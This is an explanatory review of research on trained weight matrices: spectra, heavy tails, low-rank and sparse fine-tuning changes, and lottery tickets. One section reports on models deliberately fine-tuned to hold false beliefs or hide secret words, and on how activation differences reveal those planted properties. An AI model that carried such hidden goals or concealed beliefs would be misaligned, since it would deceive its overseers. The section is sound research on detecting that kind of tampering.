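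Staats and colleagues interpret the attention-output matrices as having stayed close to their random initialization, but the evidence supports only a weaker claim. They set σ from each trained matrix's own variance, so the fit tests the shape of the spectrum but not whether its scale has changed since initialization. A spectrum also can't show whether any individual weight kept its starting value. After 1,000 training steps, even the attention-output matrix in one of Pythia's middle layers had singular vectors aligned with its inputs. It later lost this alignment, so a matrix can evidently move away from a random-looking state and return to something like it.

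Longer training may produce spectra that neither account describes. *Diffract* (2026) examines attention matrices from versions of OLMo 2 trained on different amounts of text. From about 100 billion tokens onwards, the spectra had outliers and several narrow peaks, and deviated considerably from both the heavy-tailed models and the random law. The same features appeared in models trained on 4 or 5 trillion tokens, so they were not just a temporary effect of early training.

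### Heavy tails in the individual weights

The distribution of the entries, which is a separate property from the spectrum, can also change. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracked the weights of Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The entries of all the weight matrices began with a Gaussian distribution. The query, key and value weights shifted towards a logistic distribution, which has a narrower peak and heavier tails, at around step 20,000 of 140,000. The MLP weights made a similar shift within the first few thousand steps. The attention-output weights stayed mostly Gaussian throughout, and their spectrum stayed mostly like that of a Gaussian matrix.

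No standard distribution fitted the final weights well. Most of the weights still looked roughly Gaussian, but the extreme values were larger than even a logistic distribution would produce. Conjecture, an AI safety company, took this as a sign that the weights had moved far from their initial values, contrary to what lazy training theory predicts for wide networks. The histogram shows that many of these matrices no longer resemble a Gaussian draw, but it is weaker evidence of how far the weights moved, because a small fraction of them could create the heavy tails while most moved very little.

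The bulk of a matrix's spectrum can follow the Marchenko–Pastur law even when its entries are heavy-tailed. If the entries are independent and their tails are not too heavy, the bulk is the same as for Gaussian entries. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* notes that this includes the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian and which the paper describes as typical of well-trained models. For power-law tails, where the density of an entry falls as 1/x^(1+μ), Martin and Mahoney put the boundary at μ = 4. The law still holds for very large matrices when μ is above 4, but the spectrum becomes heavy-tailed too when μ is below 4.

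If shuffling a trained matrix restores the random spectrum, the outliers must come from the arrangement of the weights, not their individual sizes. Any analysis that assumes Gaussian weights could fail because of unusually large entries even where the spectrum looks random, or because of correlations between weights even where the histogram looks Gaussian.

### Whether the bulk is noise

*Small Singular Values Matter* treats agreement with random matrix theory as evidence of randomness and deviation from it as evidence of learning. Deviation is fairly safe evidence, but agreement doesn't establish randomness, because the spectrum of a 4,096-wide matrix summarizes about 16.8 million entries in 4,096 numbers. If you rotated a random matrix so that the direction it stretches most lined up with a common input to the layer, its spectrum would still fit the theory perfectly. But an input of length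 64 in that direction would give an output of length 128, where a random-matrix analysis predicts 64.

Training can also leave information in directions that pass a randomness test. In their 2022 experiments, Staats and colleagues shuffled the labels of some CIFAR-10 images, so the network had to memorize those labels. They then set the singular values of one convolutional layer to zero, starting with the smallest. They could remove about 90% of the values before training accuracy fell sharply when the labels were correct, but only about 30% when the labels were completely random. The memorized labels depended on intermediate singular values, even though their singular vectors looked random. Memorizing arbitrary labels may leave few regularities for such a test to detect.

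The boundary between noise and information also depended on how long the networks were trained. Removing small singular values improved test accuracy in networks trained on partly wrong labels, presumably because it erased some of the memorized errors. When Staats and colleagues kept training similar networks long after they had fit all the labels, removing these values no longer helped. They concluded that information and noise had mixed across the spectrum.

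Language models also depend on small singular values. Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups by size and deleted one group at a time. Deleting the largest values did the most damage. But in the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting an intermediate tenth. The smallest tenth included outliers below the bulk, so this result is mainly evidence that small singular values can matter, rather than that the random-looking bulk does.

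Dewage and colleagues deleted singular values from attention matrices in larger models and measured the effect on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Random guessing gives about 25% on both. "Above" and "below" in the table refer to their threshold, and they randomly chose which values below it to delete.

| Model | Singular values deleted | HellaSwag | MMLU |
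|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 112,458 above | 81.4% to 25.6% | 62.7% to 26.9% |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 139,423 below | 76.1% to 75.4% | 35.2% to 29.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 below | 76.0% to 71.0% | 45.8% to 32.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 below, value matrices only | 82.1% to 64.9% | 66.0% to 25.4% |

After more than a third of all singular values in its attention matrices were deleted, LLaMA-2 kept most of its HellaSwag score but lost over half of its advantage over guessing on MMLU. In LLaMA-3, deleting about a fifth of the value matrices' singular values reduced its MMLU score to chance. Dewage and colleagues accept that the bulk is not pure noise.

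The contrast between outliers and bulk is harder to interpret. The table has no model with both deleted. Even when the number of deleted values is matched, their sizes differ. In a purely random square matrix, the values above the threshold would still account for about 72% of the squared Frobenius norm, so deleting them would remove most of the matrix whether or not it contained anything learned.

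In all these deletion experiments, damage shows that the rest of the network depends on the deleted part, but not that training put information there. Staats and colleagues demonstrated this by freezing the first two layers of a small image network at their random initial values and training the others. The network reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained version. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to use the particular random values in the frozen layers, as in the digit network that Zhang and colleagues tested.

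This explanation is less convincing for the memorized labels, since those networks differed only in the labels they learned. Memorization might also make a network more sensitive to its random features, however. In either case, the bulk's actual values matter, so replacing them with an average over random matrices would change the network being analyzed.

### A random-looking bulk without the initialization

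Even if the bulk contained only noise, that noise might not come from W0. Training on small batches gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, so each update adds some randomness to the weights. If that noise were independent and Gaussian in every entry, its sum over many steps would also be Gaussian and follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, even if nothing of W0 remained.

*Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) develops a more realistic theory, in which the spectrum depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. A follow-up, *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024), describes how the singular values spread from their initial random distribution under noisy updates. This description agreed with experiments on a simple generative network, and results from a very small GPT model gave it some support.

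Gradient noise might account for part of the heavy tail. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes a derivation by Olsen and colleagues in which gradient noise of equal strength in all directions produces a bulk with a power-law tail. Martin and Mahoney found that reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 changed the spectra of a small image network from random-like to heavy-tailed. Smaller batches make gradients noisier, so noise could explain this change. However, test accuracy rose at the same time, which suggests that the networks were also learning something different. Real gradient noise also isn't equally strong in all directions, because every update lines up with the layer's inputs.

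*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 and LLaMA models, the relative sizes of the singular values came close to their final pattern early in training, while the weights were still far from their final values. The evidence is cosine similarity, a lenient measure for sorted lists of positive numbers. Even a matrix that stretched all directions equally would score 0.85 against a random one.

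### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Random structure is also hard to tell from learned structure when researchers study a network's activity instead of its weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active elements, called latents, out of a very large set. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept the model uses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores for these latents can distinguish a trained transformer from a random one.

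The study examined trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each model's original random initialization, and two versions with new random weights. Both versions replaced trained matrices with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance. One version also randomized the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, while the other kept the trained ones. As a control, a trained model received fresh random vectors for every token, so that even repeated words had no consistent representation.

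For each version, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens, usually with 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions and 32 latents active at a time. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether the right words were highlighted in other examples.

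The scores for the trained and random transformers were much closer to each other than to the control's. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activity were also broadly similar. On some of these measures, the newly randomized models resembled the trained model more than the original initialization did. Heap and colleagues suspect this was because the new weights had the same overall size as the trained ones.

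The models did differ in the range of tokens each latent responded to. In the random transformers, latents tended to respond to one token or a few, such as the word "trainers" wherever it appeared. In the trained transformers, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had explanations that worked well. The random networks probably preserved patterns already present in the text, which are easy to explain but involve no learned computation. Heap and colleagues also showed with small artificial examples that random networks can preserve or even strengthen sparse structure in their inputs, but they did not establish whether preserving or strengthening it was more important in transformers.

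An early version of the paper concluded that sparse autoencoders may offer limited insight into what a model has learned. The more cautious revised version concludes only that high average scores are insufficient evidence that autoencoders have found meaningful features in trained models, and adds that the results do not imply that autoencoders miss such features. This seems right, because the measure of token variety showed a difference that the scores did not.

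The randomized transformers were very poor at predicting text, so similar scores also don't mean that the networks were similar. The experiment replaced whole matrices, including the outliers, so it can't show what the bulk contributes. A more direct test would keep the outliers of each trained matrix, replace the bulk with a random one of the same size and spectrum, and measure how much of the model's ability remained.

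## Low-rank changes in pretraining and fine-tuning

The spectrum of a trained matrix reflects both its starting values and the changes made in training. To study the change alone, researchers can subtract the starting matrix. They often describe this change as low-rank, meaning that it acts on only a few directions of the input. A network whose changes are low-rank can be described by its starting weights plus a fairly short list of numbers. Fine-tuning with LoRA produces low-rank changes by construction, but most long training runs change nearly every direction at least a little.

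The answer also depends on the starting point. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, starts from the random weights W0. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, W_pre. Papers on fine-tuning often write W0 for the pretrained matrix, which makes the two easy to confuse. The total change is

W − W0 = (W_pre − W0) + (W − W_pre),

and fine-tuning studies measure only the last term, not the distance from W0.

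### Rank, sparsity and size

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Almost any trained matrix has full rank, because hardly any singular value is exactly zero, so researchers use softer measures called effective ranks. These may count the singular values above 1% of the largest one, or the fewest directions that hold 90% of the squared Frobenius norm. The stable rank, another effective rank, depends much more on the strongest direction. A matrix with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones can have nearly full rank when its singular values are counted, but a very low stable rank.

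Low rank is also different from sparsity, which is the share of entries that do not change. Adding 0.001 to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of the entries, but this change has full rank. A rank-one change, by contrast, can alter every entry. Multiplying either change by 1,000 makes its norm 1,000 times larger but does not affect its rank or sparsity.

Intrinsic dimension is a property of a training problem, not of a matrix. To measure it, researchers treat all the weights as one long vector and let training move that vector only along a small number d of random directions. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches some target, such as 90% of the usual performance. It can be low even when the weight changes have high rank. If d is 1, for example, every matrix changes by a multiple of a fixed random matrix, which has full rank.

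### Why single gradients can have low rank

The gradient of a weight matrix on a single example has rank one. In a language model, each token position counts as a separate example, so a batch of several hundred thousand tokens is large enough to give a 4,096-wide gradient full rank. If gradients have low effective rank in practice, the reason must be something other than too few examples.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, proposed an explanation for why gradients can have low rank. In the networks they analyzed, which include some deep ReLU networks, the gradient of a matrix W is an average of terms A − B·W·C, where A, B and C depend on the data and the rest of the network. If A, B and C stay constant for a while, each component of the gradient shrinks by its own fixed factor at every step of plain gradient descent. The components learned fastest disappear first, so the remaining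 gradient lies in the directions that the network learns most slowly. If there are few such directions, the gradient has low rank.

The guarantee is fairly weak. Under one set of conditions, Zhao and colleagues proved only that the stable rank eventually falls to at most half the width, or 2,048 for a 4,096-wide matrix. Their proof that it falls to one requires the slowest directions to have a special structure. The argument also requires A, B and C to stay roughly constant, which can hold only for limited stretches of training.

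Low-rank gradients can add up to a high-rank change. For example, 32 updates of rank 128 can produce a full-rank change to a 4,096-wide matrix if their directions are all linearly independent. *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) gives a formula in which the sum of two matrices has a rank at least as high as either matrix's, but this is false because a nonzero matrix plus its negative has rank zero.

### Pretraining with low-rank updates

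Two methods use low-rank updates to save memory in pretraining. Both let the total change in the weights reach a much higher rank than the change made in any single stage of training.

Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023), in *ReLoRA*, froze each weight matrix and trained only the product of two thin matrices added to it. After several thousand steps, they merged this product into the frozen matrix and started a new one. At each restart, they also deleted 99% of Adam's running averages of past gradients, because these would push the new product in the same directions as the old one.

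In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, ReLoRA reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 17.27, compared with 16.83 for ordinary training and 18.23 without restarts. Raising the rank from 128 to 512 made little difference in a shorter run. The best run began with 10,000 steps of ordinary training, a third of the total. In a model with 130 million parameters, leaving out this warm start raised perplexity from 25.0 to 29.8. Low-rank updates therefore seem to be a poor substitute for ordinary training at the beginning, when the weights are still close to W0.

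Lialin and colleagues also computed the singular values of the change in a 350-million-parameter model's weights between step 5,000 and step 20,000. Ordinary training produced many singular values of moderate size, while training a single low-rank product left most of them at zero. ReLoRA came closer to the ordinary pattern, but with three products of rank 128 it could change at most 384 directions of a 1,024-wide matrix. Lialin and colleagues speculate that training is "locally low-rank", so that a low-rank update can approximate only a short stretch of it.

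GaLore, which Zhao and colleagues based on their theory, compresses the gradient and leaves the weights unrestricted. It projects each gradient onto a few directions, runs the optimizer in that smaller space, and converts the result back into an update to the full matrix. Every few hundred steps, it chooses new directions from the largest singular values of the current gradient. If the rank is 128 and the directions change completely every 200 steps, the combined updates to a 4,096-wide matrix could reach full rank in 6,400 steps. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, without a warm start, and it performed comparably to a model trained the ordinary way. *GaLore 2* (2025) still lists the way these changes of direction work as an open question.

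Some networks can also learn with weight matrices that stay low-rank throughout training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes LORO, a method that replaces each weight matrix with a product of two thin ones. LORO matched full pretraining for a model with about a billion parameters, which suggests that good low-rank solutions can exist even if ordinary training does not find them.

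### The rank of the whole pretraining change

The measurements in *ReLoRA* start after the first 5,000 steps, so they leave out the part of training closest to W0. Subtracting W0 from the final weights would also be a poor test of low rank, at least after a long run with weight decay. If decay has removed nearly all of W0, the difference W_pre − W0 contains almost the whole random matrix with its sign reversed, so it has high rank whatever the network has learned.

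The sum of the decayed updates is more informative. When almost nothing of W0 remains, this sum nearly equals W_pre, so the two have nearly the same spectrum. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the spectra of pretrained matrices in two small language models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 59% of the directions were needed to hold 90% of the squared norm, compared with 72% for random matrices of the same shapes. The stable rank was 18% of its maximum, compared with 44% for random matrices. If decay had removed W0, the accumulated updates had some strong directions but were far from low-rank.

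Altaf also compared specialist models for mathematics and programming with the general Qwen models they came from. The extra training was so extensive that the change in the weights was about as large as the weights themselves, and the cosine between the old and new weights was only 0.20 to 0.60. At least 98% of the singular values of the change were above 1% of the largest. The change's stable rank was about 19–20% of its maximum, less than half the value for random matrices. These models started from pretrained weights, but the results fit the idea that long training produces high-rank changes with a few strong directions.

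The concentration seems to develop early. *Logic Before Language* (2026) tracked the stable rank of attention matrices during language pretraining, which dropped sharply at first and then gradually levelled off. These measurements were of the weights, not their change from initialization. But a random matrix has a high stable rank, so the drop means that training added some directions strong enough to stand out from the random initialization.

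### LoRA and the case for low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the pretrained matrix fixed and trains an addition to it:

W = W_pre + (α/r) · B · A.

For a matrix of width n, B is n by r, A is r by n, and the constant α sets the scale of the addition. The addition's rank can't exceed r. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. At width 4,096 and rank 16, A and B together have 131,072 entries, which is 0.78% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

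The original motivation for LoRA came from experiments on intrinsic dimension, a measure Li and colleagues introduced in 2018. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), Aghajanyan and colleagues later applied the measure to language models and found that fine-tuning a small number of parameters was enough to reach 90% of full performance. Larger models, and models with longer pretraining, needed fewer. Hu and colleagues then hypothesized that the weight changes in fine-tuning also have a low intrinsic rank, and developed LoRA in 2021.

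This step needed its own evidence, because a change along a few random directions in the space of all weights is not necessarily a low-rank change in each matrix. The experiments also showed that a restricted search could succeed, but they did not show what unrestricted fine-tuning does. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds that the early tasks were fairly easy for modern models.

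### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using Llama-2-7B. They trained some models on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary code or mathematical text, and others on much smaller sets of questions and answers. The table shows the share of Python programming problems the models solved.

| Training | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
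|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| 20 billion tokens of code | | | 22.4% | 26.3% |

The question-and-answer results are from four passes through the data for LoRA and eight for full fine-tuning. LoRA with a high rank matched full fine-tuning on this data, but not on the large set of code. There, the best LoRA model after 20 billion tokens was about as good as full fine-tuning after 4 billion. LoRA usually preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After 20 billion tokens of code, the average score on three tests of common sense and science was 61.7% for LoRA with rank 256 and 54.5% for full fine-tuning.

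*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reached a conclusion more favourable to LoRA, but mostly consistent with these results. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it covered all the layers and used a learning rate about ten times higher. It fell behind when the data exceeded its capacity, which happened sooner at lower ranks. Very large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

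In reinforcement learning, where the model tries to solve problems and learns from a score, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines had expected this because a score carries little information. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 addition to every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so the addition could store the information. The evidence that a rank-1 change could also put it to use comes from the experiments, which covered only mathematical reasoning.

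Full fine-tuning changes weights differently from LoRA, even when both work equally well. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix with the directions of the pretrained one. LoRA often added strong directions unlike any of the pretrained ones, while full fine-tuning almost never did. They called these new directions intruder dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, the intruder dimensions disappeared when LoRA used rank 2,048. Low-rank changes probably create them because the whole effect has to fit into a few directions, so each is more likely to become an outlier. Shrinking the intruder dimensions made the models better at predicting the kind of text they were pretrained on, with little loss on the new task.

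### How low the rank of full fine-tuning is

Biderman and colleagues measured the rank of the weight change from full fine-tuning by counting the directions needed to capture 90% of its squared norm. After only 250 million tokens of code, the count was already 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks, and it grew with further training. For one 4,096-wide query matrix, the pretrained and fine-tuned weights each needed about 2,000 directions, and the change had a similar spectrum. A random square matrix of that width would need about 2,090 by the quarter-circle law, so this measure hardly distinguished the change from noise.

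Altaf showed that the apparent rank of a weight change depends strongly on the measure used. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B as percentages of the maximum possible rank. The random matrix is the difference between two independent initializations of the model.

| Matrix | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Directions holding 90% of the squared norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
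| Change from instruction fine-tuning | 97% | 54% | 10% |
| Change from text with scrambled word order | 94% | 44% | 4% |
| Pretrained weights | 98% | 59% | 18% |
| Random matrix | 99.6% | 72% | 44% |

The fine-tuning change is nearly full-rank by the first measure, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The measures differ because the change has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters.

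But a low stable rank does not show that the model has learned something simple or useful. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia gave almost the same value as fine-tuning on instructions, and the lowest value came from scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies. Nor does a low value show that two models share a starting point. Altaf found that a released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model had a cosine of 0.00 with the fine-tuned model that supposedly came from it. Yet the stable rank of their difference was 7.7% of the maximum, almost the same as the 8.0% for the change from the correct base model.

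In the seven general-purpose models that Altaf compared with their pretrained versions, the weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the pretrained weights, and the changes were 1–13% of the size of the weights. Neither the size nor the spectrum of a fine-tuning change is enough to predict its effect on the model. When Altaf added a random change to each matrix of the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real fine-tuning change, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. A change with exactly the real singular values but random directions was just as harmful, while the real change raised accuracy to 64.5%.

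### Reinforcement learning and unchanged weights

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most weights exactly as they were. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Their comparison included preference-tuning methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged.

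The changes were sparse but nearly full-rank, with ranks above 99% of the maximum. Sparse changes can easily have high rank. If a random 5% of the entries in a 4,096-wide matrix change, each row still has about 205 changed entries, and the change will almost certainly have full rank.

The main dispute is whether the sparsity comes from reinforcement learning or from the way computers store numbers. Many models use BF16, a format with about eight significant binary digits. For a weight of 1/64, the next larger number in BF16 is about 0.00012 higher, so an increase of less than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a common choice in reinforcement learning, Adam moves each weight by roughly 0.000003 per step. About 20 steps in the same direction would have to add up before the stored weight changed. If the computer keeps only the rounded weight between steps,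 each small step is lost and the weight never moves.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this explanation by repeating their training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. They also found that the changes had full rank for every training method they used.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rounding can't fully explain why so many weights appear unchanged. A common training system adds up the updates in 32-bit precision, so small changes can accumulate before they show in the BF16 copy of the model. Using a test designed for BF16, Zhu and colleagues found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity in the updates, which fits the rounding explanation. But five models trained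 from the same starting point on different data had changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap was about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 by chance.

Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a bias in reinforcement learning that depends on the pretrained model and steers updates away from its strongest directions. But part of the overlap could come from rounding. BF16 has finer steps for small weights than for large ones, so a smaller update is enough to change a small weight's stored value, and the same weights are small in every run from the same starting model. Their chance level does not account for this. Rounding is a harder explanation to apply to their other evidence, especially the finding that the overlap vanished when they rotated the weight matrices in a way that preserved the model's function.

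*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reconciled much of the disagreement by looking at individual steps. About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. The sizes of the weights and updates alone predicted that 95–98% would not change. The small learning rates that keep reinforcement learning stable also keep most updates below the rounding threshold. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also explains that the 32-bit change can be nearly dense while the BF16 difference is about 99% sparse.

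Rounding could also explain another of Mukherjee and colleagues' results. They repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, and got a nearly identical model that performed at least as well. If rounding had already removed the updates to the other weights, freezing those weights should have made little difference.

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that models whose weights exist only in BF16 need larger learning rates to make up for updates lost to rounding. Rounding can also inflate measured rank. In the last reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that 52% of the weights were unchanged and that only 3% of the directions of change were stronger than rounding error alone could produce, so a rank of 99% may mostly reflect rounding.

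Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the size of a weight change predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a small network to recognize clothing, then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones. The change in the network's output probabilities on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for the spectral norm of the weight change and 34% for the sum of absolute changes. In language models, the change in output probabilities accounted for 71%. The size of a weight change is therefore a fairly poor guide to how much a model has forgotten, even for the small changes made in fine-tuning.

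### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Comparing two models' activations can show what fine-tuning did more clearly than comparing their weights. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned to have an unusual property, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. For each of the first few token positions, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the samples to get a single vector.

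Minder and colleagues translated these vectors into words and added them to the model's activity while it was generating text. Both methods revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on false claims about baking produced words related to cooking, and a model trained on number sequences from a cat-loving teacher model produced "cat" and "kitty". An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

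The traces were probably so clear because all the training examples shared something, and the models had learned to bring it up everywhere. Removing the vectors made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, but in some cases the model then learned the intended property less well.

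Safety researchers often use narrowly fine-tuned models to test methods for detecting hidden goals or beliefs. Minder and colleagues warn that these models may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as ordinary chat models. A method that succeeds on them may be detecting a constant bias that more varied training would not leave. The same caution applies to low-rank analysis, since a small, simple change to the weights is most likely to be enough when the task is narrow.

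### What a low-rank change offers an analyst

A LoRA addition gives an analyst a short and exact description of what fine-tuning changed. For an input x, the layer's output is

W_pre · x + (α/r) · B · (A · x),

and at rank 16 the second term depends on x only through the 16 numbers in A·x. In a model with 32 layers and seven such matrices per layer, that makes 3,584 numbers for each token. Someone who could already predict how the pretrained model behaves would need to work out how these numbers are distributed and how their effects combine in later layers. That could still be difficult, because even a rank-one change can dominate a layer's output for some inputs. The near-linear fine-tuning that occurs on some tasks would make it easier.

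The weight change from full fine-tuning is much harder to describe compactly. In Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf found that deleting the weakest 17% of the change's directions, which held about 1% of its squared norm, had no measurable effect on school mathematics. Keeping only the strongest directions, which held 41% of the squared norm, lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points. A summary of the strongest directions might therefore be useful, but an analyst could not assume that the other directions were unimportant.

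In either case, the description is relative to the pretrained weights, W_pre. A rank-16 addition to all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 40 million parameters, while the pretrained model has nearly 7 billion. An analysis starting from the random initialization, W0, would have to follow those nearly 7 billion weights through pretraining, and the available measurements give little reason to expect their changes during pretraining to be low-rank.

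## Lottery tickets and what training keeps from the start

Pruning shortens the description of a trained network by deleting most of its weights. A network can often lose 90% of them and keep its accuracy after a little further training. Some of these sparse networks can also be trained from scratch if the remaining weights start from their original random values. This doesn't imply that trained networks stay close to their initialization, W0, because deleting the other weights is itself a large change, and the choice of which ones to delete can contain much of what the network learned.

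### The hypothesis and the pruning procedure

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller one that could have trained just as well alone. Let m be a mask, with a one for every weight that stays and a zero for every weight that goes, and let m ⊙ W0 be the initial weights with the others set to zero. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which training m ⊙ W0, with the deleted weights held at zero,

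- reaches at least the full network's test accuracy,
- takes no more training steps, and
- uses far fewer weights.

Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. They searched for tickets by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw the random weights W0 and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the remaining weights with the smallest absolute values, typically 20% of them.
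4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the saved copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough.

About 11% of the weights remain after ten rounds of pruning, and 3.5% remain after fifteen. The resulting ticket takes its starting values from the initial weights W0, but its mask comes from many complete training runs.

In a network with 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits, tickets matched the full network with only 3.6% of the weights. Tickets with 21% of the weights learned fastest, reaching their lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. When the same weights were kept but started from new random values, accuracy fell below the full network's once 21% of the weights remained, whereas with the original values this didn't happen until 2.9% remained. In three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, tickets were more accurate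 than the full network as long as more than 2% of the weights remained.

Frankle and Carbin found that, in the digit network, the weights that ended up in the winning ticket had moved further during training than the others. This contradicts an explanation they had considered, that tickets win because their weights start close to their final values. Part of the difference may come from the pruning rule, which favours weights that grow. They also found that deleting the smallest weights of W0 before any training worked even worse than giving a learned mask fresh random values, so the ticket can't be identified from the sizes of the initial weights.

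Frankle and Carbin also made a stronger conjecture, that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork inside the full network. They presented it as untested, and the existence of tickets does not establish it.

### Rewinding and linear connectivity

The original procedure failed in larger networks. Even in the 2018 experiments, the deeper image networks had tickets only when the learning rate was low or rose gradually at the start of training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) changed step 4 to correct this. It reset the surviving weights to their values after k steps of training instead of to W0, and called this rewinding.

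They connected the success of rewinding to a test of how much the order of the training data matters. The test trains a network for k steps, makes two copies, and finishes training them on differently ordered and altered images. If the copies end with weights W₁ and W₂, it then measures the error of networks with weights

(1 − t) · W₁ + t · W₂

for values of t between 0 and 1. If the error rises by less than 2 percentage points along this line, the network counts as stable at step k, and the two results are linearly mode connected.

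Of the full networks with standard training settings, only the digit network was stable from W0. In the others, the error at points between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. They became stable after 1.5% to 3% of training on CIFAR-10, and after 16% to 20% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. So W0 alone does not determine which connected region these networks reach at the end of training.

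The pruned networks became stable sooner. The table's last column gives the point in training after which the pruned network is stable. Rewinding to about that point also restored the full network's accuracy.

| Network | Full network | Pruned, initial values | Pruned, fresh random values | Stable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 0.8% |
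| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 3.5% |

In the four larger networks, the original initial values were hardly better than a new random draw. The useful starting weights came from a network that had already learned something. For example, when the full ResNet-20 became stable, its test error had fallen to about 25%, compared with 8.3% at the end of training.

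Stability and accuracy were correlated at many levels of sparsity, but this does not show that one causes the other, and the correlation has limits. With less than 13.4% of its weights, ResNet-20 did not match the full network's accuracy from any rewinding point that Frankle and colleagues tried.

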